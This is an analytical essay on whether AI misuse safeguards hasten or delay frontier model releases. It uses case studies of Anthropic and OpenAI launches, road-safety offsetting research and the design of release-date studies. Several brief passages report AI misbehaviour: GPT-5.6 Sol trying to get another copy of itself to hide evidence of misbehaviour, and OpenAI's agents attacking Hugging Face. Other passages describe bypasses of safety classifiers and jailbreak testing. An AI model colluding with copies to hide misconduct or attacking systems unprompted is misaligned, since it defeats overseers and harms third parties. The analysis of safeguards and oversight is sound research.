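To detect offsetting, raters would need to estimate how much harm each release could do with its safeguards on, and add this up over a year. For this, they would need to know what each model could do without safeguards, how many people use it, and how well its safeguards work. They would have to measure the safeguards the same way for every model, for example by the hours a skilled attacker needs to defeat them. They would also need to know when the safeguard was ready, when the company released the model, and preferably what release date it had planned before the safeguard existed.

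The institute's appendices contain some useful evidence that is hard to see from the grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release lasted between two and three weeks. OpenAI also reported that outside testing finished only after its own staff were using the model widely, whereas Meta's finished before its staff were doing so. If raters collected these details for every model, they could see whether testing shrank as safeguards improved.

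The appendices also show that Anthropic ran controlled trials of how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biology, but ran none for its successor, Opus 4.7. For that model, it relied on expert testers and automated tests. This could be an example of offsetting if confidence in the safeguards persuaded Anthropic to skip slow studies and launch sooner. But Anthropic also judged Opus 4.7 less capable than its Mythos Preview, so it may have seen less need for a new trial.

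Outsiders will rarely get planned release dates or unpublished test results unless a law gives them access. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a company that met every requirement would pass even if it used each new safeguard to release faster.

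## Models released once a safeguard was ready

Cases where a developer held a model back until a safeguard was ready come closest to showing that the safeguard made the release possible. Each case can still count as a delay or an acceleration, depending on what the developer would otherwise have done.

Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model on day 0 and releases it on day 60, when a safeguard for it is ready. Whether the safeguard sped up the release depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model unprotected on day 0, the safeguard delayed the release by 60 days. If it would have released the model unprotected on day 150, perhaps because a rival had launched something similar, the safeguard brought the release forward by 90 days. If it would never have released the model, the safeguard made the release possible.

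Claude Opus 4 is an early example. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with protections that its policy reserved for models able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it added the protections as a precaution. They included tighter security against theft and classifiers that block dangerous questions about such weapons. Anthropic has used similar classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

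These protections can only have delayed the release compared with launching without them, though outsiders don't know by how much. They also let Anthropic launch before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Some risk remained because the classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this coverage was enough.

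### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same skill to break into computers before anyone fixed the flaws, so Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first.

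Mythos Preview posed a much greater danger than earlier models. In a test on a stripped-down version of the Firefox browser, it turned known crashes into a working attack in 70.8% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic offered to the public before June, did so in 8.8%.

Anthropic said in advance that a wider release would require safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on an Opus model, which would be less dangerous if they failed. In the 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was keeping such models from the public because nobody in the industry had strong enough safeguards. It promised a general release once it had built them. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards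 that a general release required.

These statements are useful evidence because Anthropic named its condition two months before the release. A company explaining a launch afterwards can choose whichever reason sounds best.

### The release of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the June post, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and which Anthropic gave only to its Glasswing partners. Both are slightly more capable than Mythos Preview.

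Fable differs in its safeguards. In every conversation, a small detector checks the model's internal activity for signs of a cyberattack. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and the two together determine whether to block the request. If they block it, Opus 4.8 answers instead in Anthropic's own apps. Other classifiers block most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic also blocked some work on building frontier models because it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards.

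Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said that releasing Fable at that point was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). This is about as close as a developer has come to saying publicly that a safeguard caused a release.

The launch is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written a week earlier. The company can't have built the safeguards in those seven days, because its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking them in the weeks before launch. Anthropic may have meant only, in the June post, that the safeguards hadn't yet passed their final tests.

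Alternatively, Anthropic may have settled for less than it had wanted. The June post called for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of legitimate work. The ones it launched were strong but imprecise. Anthropic explains in the system card that it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly".

The faster release left customers with a less useful product. A biologist with an innocent question got an answer from a weaker model, and security professionals lost much of what made the new model valuable to them. A developer in a hurry can often launch sooner by blocking more requests. This makes the product less useful but no more dangerous, so it isn't offsetting.

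Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch in June. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, Nolan reports, and it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The new model was priced at $10 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. If the lower price reflects lower running costs, Anthropic may have been unable to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April even with perfect safeguards. Capacity was still tight in June, when Anthropic planned to include Fable in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks.

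Anthropic probably would not have released such a model without the safeguards, and money and competition made it hurry to finish them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

### The risk that remained

In tests where no one tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making progress on cyberattacks. They also flagged 407 of 410 runs of a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, though only after 27 steps on average. Anthropic concluded that Fable gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did.

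If so, the public got Fable, a much more capable model, at roughly the same risk of cyberattack as the model before it. Anthropic could instead have lowered that risk by putting the new classifiers on Opus 4.8 and releasing nothing stronger. Compared with that alternative, releasing Fable increased capability but gave up the whole reduction in risk that the classifiers would have provided.

The classifiers were harder to beat than earlier ones, but not unbeatable. Outside testers competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic released the model anyway and acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make finding one so slow and expensive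 that it could catch attackers first, so it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models. It thought a determined and well-funded state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. Classifiers don't protect against theft of the weights, because a thief can run the model without them.

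Anthropic made the launch decision itself, and its written rules gave it a lot of freedom. Its compliance framework put Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers for cyberattack risk, but the company chose to add the new cyber safeguards because of the model's test results. Its public promises in April and May therefore restrained it more than its formal thresholds did.

### Nineteen days off the market

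On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department sent the order in a letter, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

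The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It also argued that recalling models over a narrow bypass would essentially halt new frontier releases if the standard applied to every company. That is probably right if any bypass justifies a recall, since Anthropic believes every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some way.

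Anthropic then trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

Fable came back on the market after Anthropic improved a safeguard. The new classifier seems to have sped up the release compared with leaving Fable unavailable, but it may not have been what persuaded the government. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after agreeing to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic could have made all of these promises without a new classifier.

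### How far to trust the classifiers

The bypass was less serious than the government's response suggests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them may reach only harmless material. The comparison with weaker models suggests that this happened here. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the bypass, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, since the other models are available to the public. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

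But the bypass shows that thousands of hours of testing can miss weaknesses that others later find. If a skilled attacker needs 5,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and discoveries come at random, a team that tests for 1,000 hours has an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) of finding none. If 5,000 equally skilled people outside the company then spend ten hours each, they would find about ten. The danger is smaller in practice because many attackers are less skilled than professional testers, and Anthropic may detect some of them before they succeed. Still, finding no jailbreak in 1,000 hours is weak evidence that a model will resist attack once hundreds of millions of people can use it.

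Mistakes about a safeguard's effectiveness also matter more when the model is more dangerous. For example, if a model would cause 1 unit of harm without protection, a safeguard that removes half of it leaves 0.5. If the safeguard removes only 40%, the remaining harm is 0.6, a fifth more than expected. If a model would cause 10 units of harm, a safeguard that removes 95% also leaves 0.5. But if this safeguard is also ten percentage points worse than the developer thinks, the remaining harm is 1.5, three times as much as expected.

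A developer that uses better safeguards to release more powerful models moves from the first situation towards the second. Its estimate of the remaining risk may stay the same, while an error in that estimate could cause more harm.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can learn about it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would make it harder for officials to recall a model over a trivial bypass or for a developer to dismiss a serious one.

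### GPT-5.6 and the government's preview

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to slow the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The request came out of conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners and gave the government their details. It released the model to the public on 9 July.

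The main danger was that a capable model would help people carry out cyberattacks, and the safeguard was a limit on access. OpenAI chose to comply with terms the government set. According to TechCentral, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked having the government pick the customers.

Limiting the preview to selected partners delayed public access by 13 days, if OpenAI would otherwise have launched fully on 26 June. This is one of the better-measured delays in the industry, because OpenAI confirmed that it was postponing a full public launch and explained why. The preview also gave the partners access that a complete hold would have prevented. OpenAI defended it as the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, compared with a longer wait that must have seemed a real possibility while Fable was still unavailable.

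It is less clear that a new safeguard made the public release possible. OpenAI may have strengthened its protections during the preview, or officials may have finished their review. The GPT-5.6 release is therefore weak evidence that technical safeguards speed up releases.

Limiting access also did little to reduce the risk that the model would misbehave on its own, since it could do so even for an approved customer. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR considered the model's limited capability more important than good behaviour in protecting against catastrophic loss of control. It also warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

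### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied its own rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it warned that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then strengthened its security and monitoring, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) compares this arrangement with Anthropic's.

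The 27 days between the warning and the launch are a poor measure of how long the safeguards delayed the release. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks during this period, but it may have needed much of the remaining time to finish the model anyway. It may also have planned to launch before 7 August, in which case the delay was longer.

The safeguards clearly sped up the release if the alternative was no release at all. Without them, OpenAI's policy would have barred it from releasing a model at the Critical level, and the company later showed with GPT-6.1 Astra that it was willing to cancel a launch. The safeguards also sped up the release if OpenAI would otherwise have taken longer to meet its own standard.

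Refusing cyber requests protects against criminals, but not against a model that attacks something on its own initiative. That gap was serious so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring can catch some of this behaviour, but GPT-6.1 Astra's testers had been unable to determine whether the model was safe. Better misuse classifiers wouldn't have made Astra releasable, since the problem was the model's own behaviour.

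### Comparing the baselines

The table compares each release with the three alternatives. The first column measures delays from the day the developer announced the restriction or warning, on the assumption that it would otherwise have launched the model that day. Fable's delay instead runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Compared with release without the safeguard | Compared with no release | Compared with a later release |
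|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Brake, length unknown | Accelerator | Accelerator if Anthropic would have finished testing the danger first |
| Claude Fable 5 | Brake, about 63 days | Accelerator | Accelerator, perhaps by months if Anthropic would have waited for rivals to catch up |
| GPT-5.6 | Brake for the public, 13 days | Accelerator, starting with selected partners | Accelerator if officials would have insisted on a longer hold |
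| GPT-6 Astra | Brake, about 27 days | Accelerator | Accelerator if OpenAI would have needed longer to meet its standard |

The safeguard probably brought Fable's release forward, by an unknown amount, because the most plausible alternative was a later release. An unprotected release in April is the least realistic alternative, since Anthropic already had a model that customers would have paid for and kept it from the public for two months. It's also hard to believe the company would have waited forever. It had said from the start that it wanted to offer models like Mythos widely, and it expected rivals to have them within a year.

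The safeguard may also have brought forward later models. The first model of a dangerous new kind has to wait while its developer builds a safeguard, but later models can reuse most of that work. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, without first offering only a restricted version for two months. In their system card, Anthropic said they had the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cyber evaluations.

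Reusing a safeguard only works for a while, because attackers have more reason to defeat the safeguard with each new model. Fable 5.2 followed in November, but by the end of that month Anthropic had paused general releases. If the company resumes them as soon as its misuse classifiers improve, the public release date of a stronger model will again have depended on better classifiers.

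## What the schedule would have been without the safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, once its new classifiers were ready. How much the classifiers changed that date depends on when Anthropic would have released the model without them. For any release,

effect of the safeguard = actual release date − release date without the safeguard.

A negative number means the safeguard brought the release forward, and a positive number means it delayed the release. If Anthropic would otherwise have waited until 1 September, the effect was −84 days. If it would have launched the model unprotected on 7 April, the effect was +63 days.

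Nobody ever observes when a model would have been released without its safeguard, because a company can't release the same model twice, once with the safeguard and once without it. Medical researchers have the same problem with a single patient, so they give a drug to a random half of a large group and compare the averages. No developer is going to decide at random whether a dangerous model gets a safeguard, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare.

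"Without the safeguard" can mean that the safeguard failed its tests or that nobody tried to build it, and the release date could differ between the two cases. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch. If it had never started that project, some of them might have worked on the model itself and finished it sooner.

Some models also never come out. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, so an average of release dates would have to omit it, even though cancellation is the longest possible delay. A researcher could instead compare the share of models that developers release within, say, 90 days of finishing training.

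### Why the missing date is hard to estimate

Safeguards and capabilities often arrive together, which makes their effects on release schedules hard to separate. The public got Fable's classifiers and a much more capable model on the same day. Coding agents add to the difficulty because they help engineers finish both classifiers and the next model sooner. A company could release faster after every new safeguard even if none of the safeguards caused the speedup.

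Developers also plan around safeguards that don't exist yet. Suppose a company that launches every 60 days learns in January that a good classifier will probably be ready in June. It immediately starts bigger projects and begins launching every 50 days. When the classifier arrives, the time between launches falls to 45 days. A researcher who compares the months before and after June finds an effect of 5 days, when the true effect is 15.

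The public record is also skewed because delays look responsible, so companies announce them far more readily than accelerations. Suppose a developer changes its schedule ten times, with five delays of two weeks and five accelerations of two weeks. The average change is zero, but if outsiders hear about four of the delays and one of the accelerations, they will calculate an average delay of 8.4 days. All seven measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November 2026 were delays or waits.

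Rivals also react to one another. If a classifier lets one company launch 10 days earlier, a competitor without it may hurry and launch 6 days earlier. Comparing the two gives an effect of 4 days, although the classifier brought both launches forward by more than that. The competitor may also copy the classifier, and then no company without the classifier is left for comparison. Amodei hopes companies will copy each other in this way, and part of his case for what he calls a race to the top is that others can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them.

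### Peltzman's projection of road deaths

Economists studying car safety had to estimate a similar missing number. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, windshields that resist penetration and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to the economics website Econlib. To find out how many lives the rules had saved, Sam Peltzman asked his research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant couldn't find any benefit, Peltzman recalls in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

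To make such an estimate, researchers first work out how road deaths varied with economic, demographic and other factors before the rules. They then use the values of those factors in later years to project how many people would have died without the rules. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and the actual number of deaths.

Peltzman found that fewer people died inside cars than he would have expected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, which cancelled out the gain. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) adds that total accidents rose well above what he would have expected without the rules. The pedestrian deaths matter to the argument because seat belts don't protect pedestrians. If those deaths rise after drivers get seat belts, and nothing else has changed, people must be driving differently.

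*Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a study of the same question, reports more cautiously that its evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" since the rules came in.

*Reason* reported that highway safety campaigners were hostile. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted the result with several studies that had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. He noted that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures and on a hypothesis that drivers have a "demand for risk".

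A small change in the assumed trend can reverse the conclusion drawn from a projection. If the death rate had been falling by 3% a year before the rules, seven more years at that pace would bring it to 81% of its old level. If the decline would have slowed to 1% a year even without the rules, the rate would be at 93%. An actual rate of 85% would mean that the rules raised deaths by 5% in the first case but cut them by 9% in the second. Motorcyclist deaths could also have risen because more people were riding.

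Four years later, Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used a different method to estimate how many people would have died without the federal standards. He compared vehicles under different safety rules, using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. He concluded that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars also hit and killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas offsetting predicts that they would kill more.

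Robertson's comparison is more convincing on one point, because the vehicles he compared were on the road in the same years, with the same economy and fuel prices. But people who buy newer cars may drive differently from people who keep old ones, and adjusting for a car's age may not correct for that difference.

Projecting AI release dates from past trends is at least as risky. By Segreto's count, the average gap between Anthropic's flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025. In early 2026 it was 29 days, after Anthropic had added more safeguards. If the gap would have shrunk to 26 days without them, the same proportional drop as the year before, the safeguards appear to have lengthened it by 3 days. If it would have stayed at 55 days, they appear to have shortened it by 26 days. Two years of data can't show which projection is better.

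Peltzman's use of pedestrians is more promising for AI. A misuse classifier does nothing to prevent a model from acting badly on its own. If a developer accepted more of that risk after gaining a better classifier, that would suggest offsetting. A researcher would need to compare the developer's other models, or rivals without the classifier, to tell whether the risk was rising anyway, since more capable models tend to carry more of both risks.

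### Why racing drivers gave a cleaner comparison

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, thought offsetting had been hard to find mainly because accident data were too aggregated. National totals combine millions of drivers on different roads. Laws, weather and road conditions vary too much between regions for easy comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

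Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, where the same drivers compete on the same tracks as their cars become safer. According to the post *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the cars are also similar, safety equipment is compulsory, races rarely take place in the wet, and Sobel and Nesbit used public race and accident data from 1972 to 1993. They concluded that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer.

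*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) used the introduction of a major safety rule as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter might. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) identifies the safety device as HANS, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. After the rule came in, accidents on the track increased, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews, who, like Peltzman's pedestrians, got no protection from the device.

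The head restraints that NASCAR required don't make a car faster, so any change in driving is more likely to come from the added safety. NASCAR also imposed the rule on everyone, whereas each AI developer chooses when to add a safeguard and may do so because it already plans to speed up its releases. And NASCAR holds dozens of races a year, so two decades provide hundreds of observations.

The NASCAR results still rely on comparing earlier races with later ones, and other things about the sport changed over time. The drivers also win prizes for driving close to the limit. Frontier developers are more like racing drivers than ordinary motorists in that respect, but the size of the effect in NASCAR can't be used to estimate its size in AI.

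### Releases before and after a new safeguard

The nearest equivalent for AI is an event study. A researcher picks the date a developer started using a safeguard, such as May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The researcher then compares the gaps between releases before and after that date. The difference measures the safeguard's effect only if nothing else changed at the same time and the developer didn't adjust its plans in advance.

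Comparing the change in a company's average gap between launches with the change at a rival that lacked the safeguard removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's average gap fell by 31 days, counting every launch in Epoch's data, while Google's rose by 9. If Anthropic had gained a safeguard at the start of 2026 and Google hadn't, the estimate would be that the safeguard shortened Anthropic's gap by 40 days. That estimate would be right only if both companies' gaps would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard.

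Without the safeguards, Anthropic would probably have released models on about the same schedule, since it was speeding up for other reasons, mainly AI's help with its research. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If release gaps shrank in proportion to faster progress, this speed-up would account for the whole drop in Anthropic's gap, from 66 days in 2025 to about 35 in 2026, without any effect from safeguards.

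At the lower end of METR's interval, though, the gap would have fallen only to 44 days, so safeguards might have shortened it by another 9 days. At the upper end, it would have fallen to 24 days, so safeguards might have delayed each release by 11 days. The calculation is crude because Anthropic's releases also became smaller. But even a careful estimate of one competing cause has too wide a range to show whether safeguards sped up releases or slowed them down.

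Studying the gaps between releases can also miss a shift in the whole schedule. Suppose a developer releases a model every 35 days, and a new safeguard brings every later launch forward by 21 days. The first gap shrinks to 14 days, but the rest stay at 35. The average over ten gaps falls by only 2.1 days, so the study would almost certainly miss that every later model came out three weeks early.

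### Labs that paused and labs that didn't

A researcher could make a different comparison using the pauses of 2026, by checking how much later OpenAI and Anthropic released models after their pauses against release timing at Google and Meta over the same months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's pace.

This design assumes that Google and Meta show what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done without pausing. But OpenAI paused after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused after an unusually fast year, so the labs were already in different situations. Google and Meta could also have reacted to the pauses. The comparison would overstate the delay if they hurried to win customers while their rivals waited, and understate it if they became more cautious. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind supported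 Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that doesn't show that it slowed its own work.

Four companies are also too few for a convincing result. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down the most, four companies form only six possible pairs, so that result would happen by chance one time in six, or 17%, far above the 5% that researchers usually accept. Adding xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would make 21 possible pairs and lower that probability to 4.8%, so even the clearest possible result would only just meet the 5% standard.

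This comparison measures the effect of pausing. Testing whether safeguards speed up releases would require looking at the end of a pause. If engineering luck makes Anthropic's misuse detection good enough a month earlier than expected, and a general release follows a month early, the safeguard probably caused the earlier release. Outsiders would need to know when Anthropic expected the detection to be ready and when it was.

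### Plans, forecasts and court documents

The expected release date can come from a plan or forecast made before a safeguard's results are known. For example, OpenAI reportedly meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Counting the whole wait until 17 November, up to 47 days, as a safety delay assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have met its plan, and software companies often don't. If its launches normally slip by three weeks, at most 26 of those days need another explanation.

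Plans that leak to the press aren't a fair sample either, because journalists are more likely to hear about a launch date when the company has just missed it. The company may also have set the date expecting the safeguard to work, in which case the date doesn't show what the schedule would have been without it.

Public forecasts could also help show how much a safeguard affects the schedule. Suppose forecasters' median release date for a model moves from 1 October to 20 October on the day the company says its classifier failed a test. Little else is likely to have changed that day, so the 19-day shift is an estimate of how much the classifier affects the release date. But it reflects what outsiders believe about the company, and they may be wrong.

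Internal documents would be better evidence than any of these. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could force the company to hand over emails, launch calendars and meeting minutes. The most useful document would be a contingency plan, such as an instruction to launch on 9 June if the classifier passes and in September if it doesn't. Such a plan would give both dates as they were set before anyone knew whether the classifier would pass.

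The suit may not produce anything of the kind. It arose from the attack on Hugging Face, so the documents may concern internal tests more than launches, and courts often let companies keep commercial plans secret. Lawsuits also tend to follow incidents, so we would learn most from them about the launches that went wrong. Employees who expect lawyers to read their messages may be careful about which reasons they write down.

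Interviews have a similar limit, because people are bad at judging what would have happened otherwise. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The company's measured progress had roughly doubled. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a researcher who had only the first would badly overestimate how much AI had sped up the company. Employees could be just as far off when asked how long they would have waited for a safeguard.

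### How many releases a study would need

Even if none of these problems existed, there would be too few releases to detect a modest effect. OpenAI and Anthropic launched a model about every 35 days in 2026. Assume that the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 days, which means that a typical gap differs from the average by roughly that much. Suppose a safeguard shortens the average gap by 7 days, to 28. The number of gaps a study needs on each side of the safeguard's arrival is

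n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 7² ≈ 128.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The study needs 128 gaps between releases before the safeguard and another 128 after it. At one release every 35 days, each set takes about twelve years.

| Gaps on each side | Time on each side | Smallest change the study would reliably detect |
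|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 months | 32 days |
| 10 | 1 year | 25 days |
| 20 | 2 years | 18 days |
| 32 | 3 years | 14 days |
| 128 | 12 years | 7 days |

A study with a year of data on each side could detect only a change of at least 25 days, which would cut the average gap between releases from 35 days to 10. A safeguard could make releases 20% more frequent for years without anyone being able to show it statistically. A study of this size that finds no effect is therefore very weak evidence against offsetting.

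The number of gaps the study needs depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it is 10 days instead of 20, the study needs 32 gaps before and 32 after, and if it is 30 days, it needs 288 before and 288 after. Adding a comparison company increases the number needed, because that company's gaps vary too. With a standard deviation of 20 days, the study then needs about 256 gaps before and 256 after from each company, or roughly 25 years of data for each period.

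Pooling data from several developers would help, but less than it seems to. If ten developers each gained a similar safeguard and released a model every 35 days, 13 gaps per developer on each side would be enough, and 13 gaps take about 15 months. But most developers release less often, and their gaps aren't independent, since a chip shortage or a rival's surprise launch can affect many developers at once.

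More data would reduce only the random error. If a developer always speeds up its research in the same month that it gains a safeguard, even a study of a thousand releases would give a precise but wrong estimate of the safeguard's effect. The market would also change greatly in twelve years.

### Records that would settle more

Planned dates would make the problem much smaller, because researchers could study how far each release departed from its own plan instead of how far apart the releases were. If those departures had a standard deviation of 7 days, a study could detect a 7-day shift with about 16 releases on each side, or 18 months of data. It could also detect a safeguard that moved every launch forward by the same amount.

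The developer would have to log its plans before it knew whether the safeguard worked. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't choose a more flattering one later.

| Record | When the developer makes it | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release date | Before the safeguard's test results | Gives the expected date |
| Fallback date if the safeguard fails | At the same time | Comes closest to the date without the safeguard |
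| End of training | On the day | Shows how long a finished model waited |
| Test results for the safeguard | On the day | Shows whether the release followed the result |
| Each change to the release date, with the reason | When leaders decide on it | Separates safeguards from rivals, computing shortages and product faults |
| Tests that the developer shortened or left out | Before launch | Shows whether the time came from weaker testing |

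The fallback date matters most, but it is only a plan, and leaders may change their minds when a safeguard fails. Some safeguards will fail, and researchers could then check how closely the company followed its fallback plans. If it usually launched within a week of the fallback date, the fallback dates for its other models would be believable too.

Test results would also allow a comparison between models whose classifiers barely passed and models whose classifiers barely failed. Suppose a company requires a classifier to block 99% of attacks. Classifiers that block 99.1% and 98.9% are nearly the same, but only the first passes. If models with classifiers just above the threshold come out weeks before models with classifiers just below it, passing the test probably caused the difference. The comparison would need many such close results, so it would require data from several developers over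 several years.

Even a perfect log would miss part of the effect, because a fallback date shows only what a company would do if a safeguard failed after it had built the model. To learn which models the company would have built if it had never expected a safeguard, researchers would need to know why it decided to start training.

Companies could also manipulate the log. To look cautious, a developer could record an impossibly early release date and describe the time between that date and the actual release as a safety delay. Someone independent would have to check the log against other evidence, such as computing reservations, customer contracts and launch event bookings. Evaluators who work inside the company could do this, and they could also talk to staff in private and see when a safeguard actually passed its tests. Publishing the log a year later would keep the company's current plans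 secret but would still reveal something about how the company works.

### What developers share with evaluators now

Developers must have launch plans of some kind, since they have to reserve computing power and prepare customers. But no developer is publicly known to keep a log of planned release dates recorded before safeguard results come in, or to give outsiders a full history of its schedule changes. Anthropic and OpenAI now share other internal records, some of which would be useful.

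Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Release plans aren't on that list, so METR may be able to see them. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

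This arrangement followed smaller ones. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disagreements like this matter for release dates because the later a developer recognises that its models have crossed a threshold, the later it has to meet the attached requirements.

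METR's eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best guide to what deep access can achieve. METR asked how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which is the same kind of question as how fast a developer would have released models without safeguards. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing and interviews with researchers.

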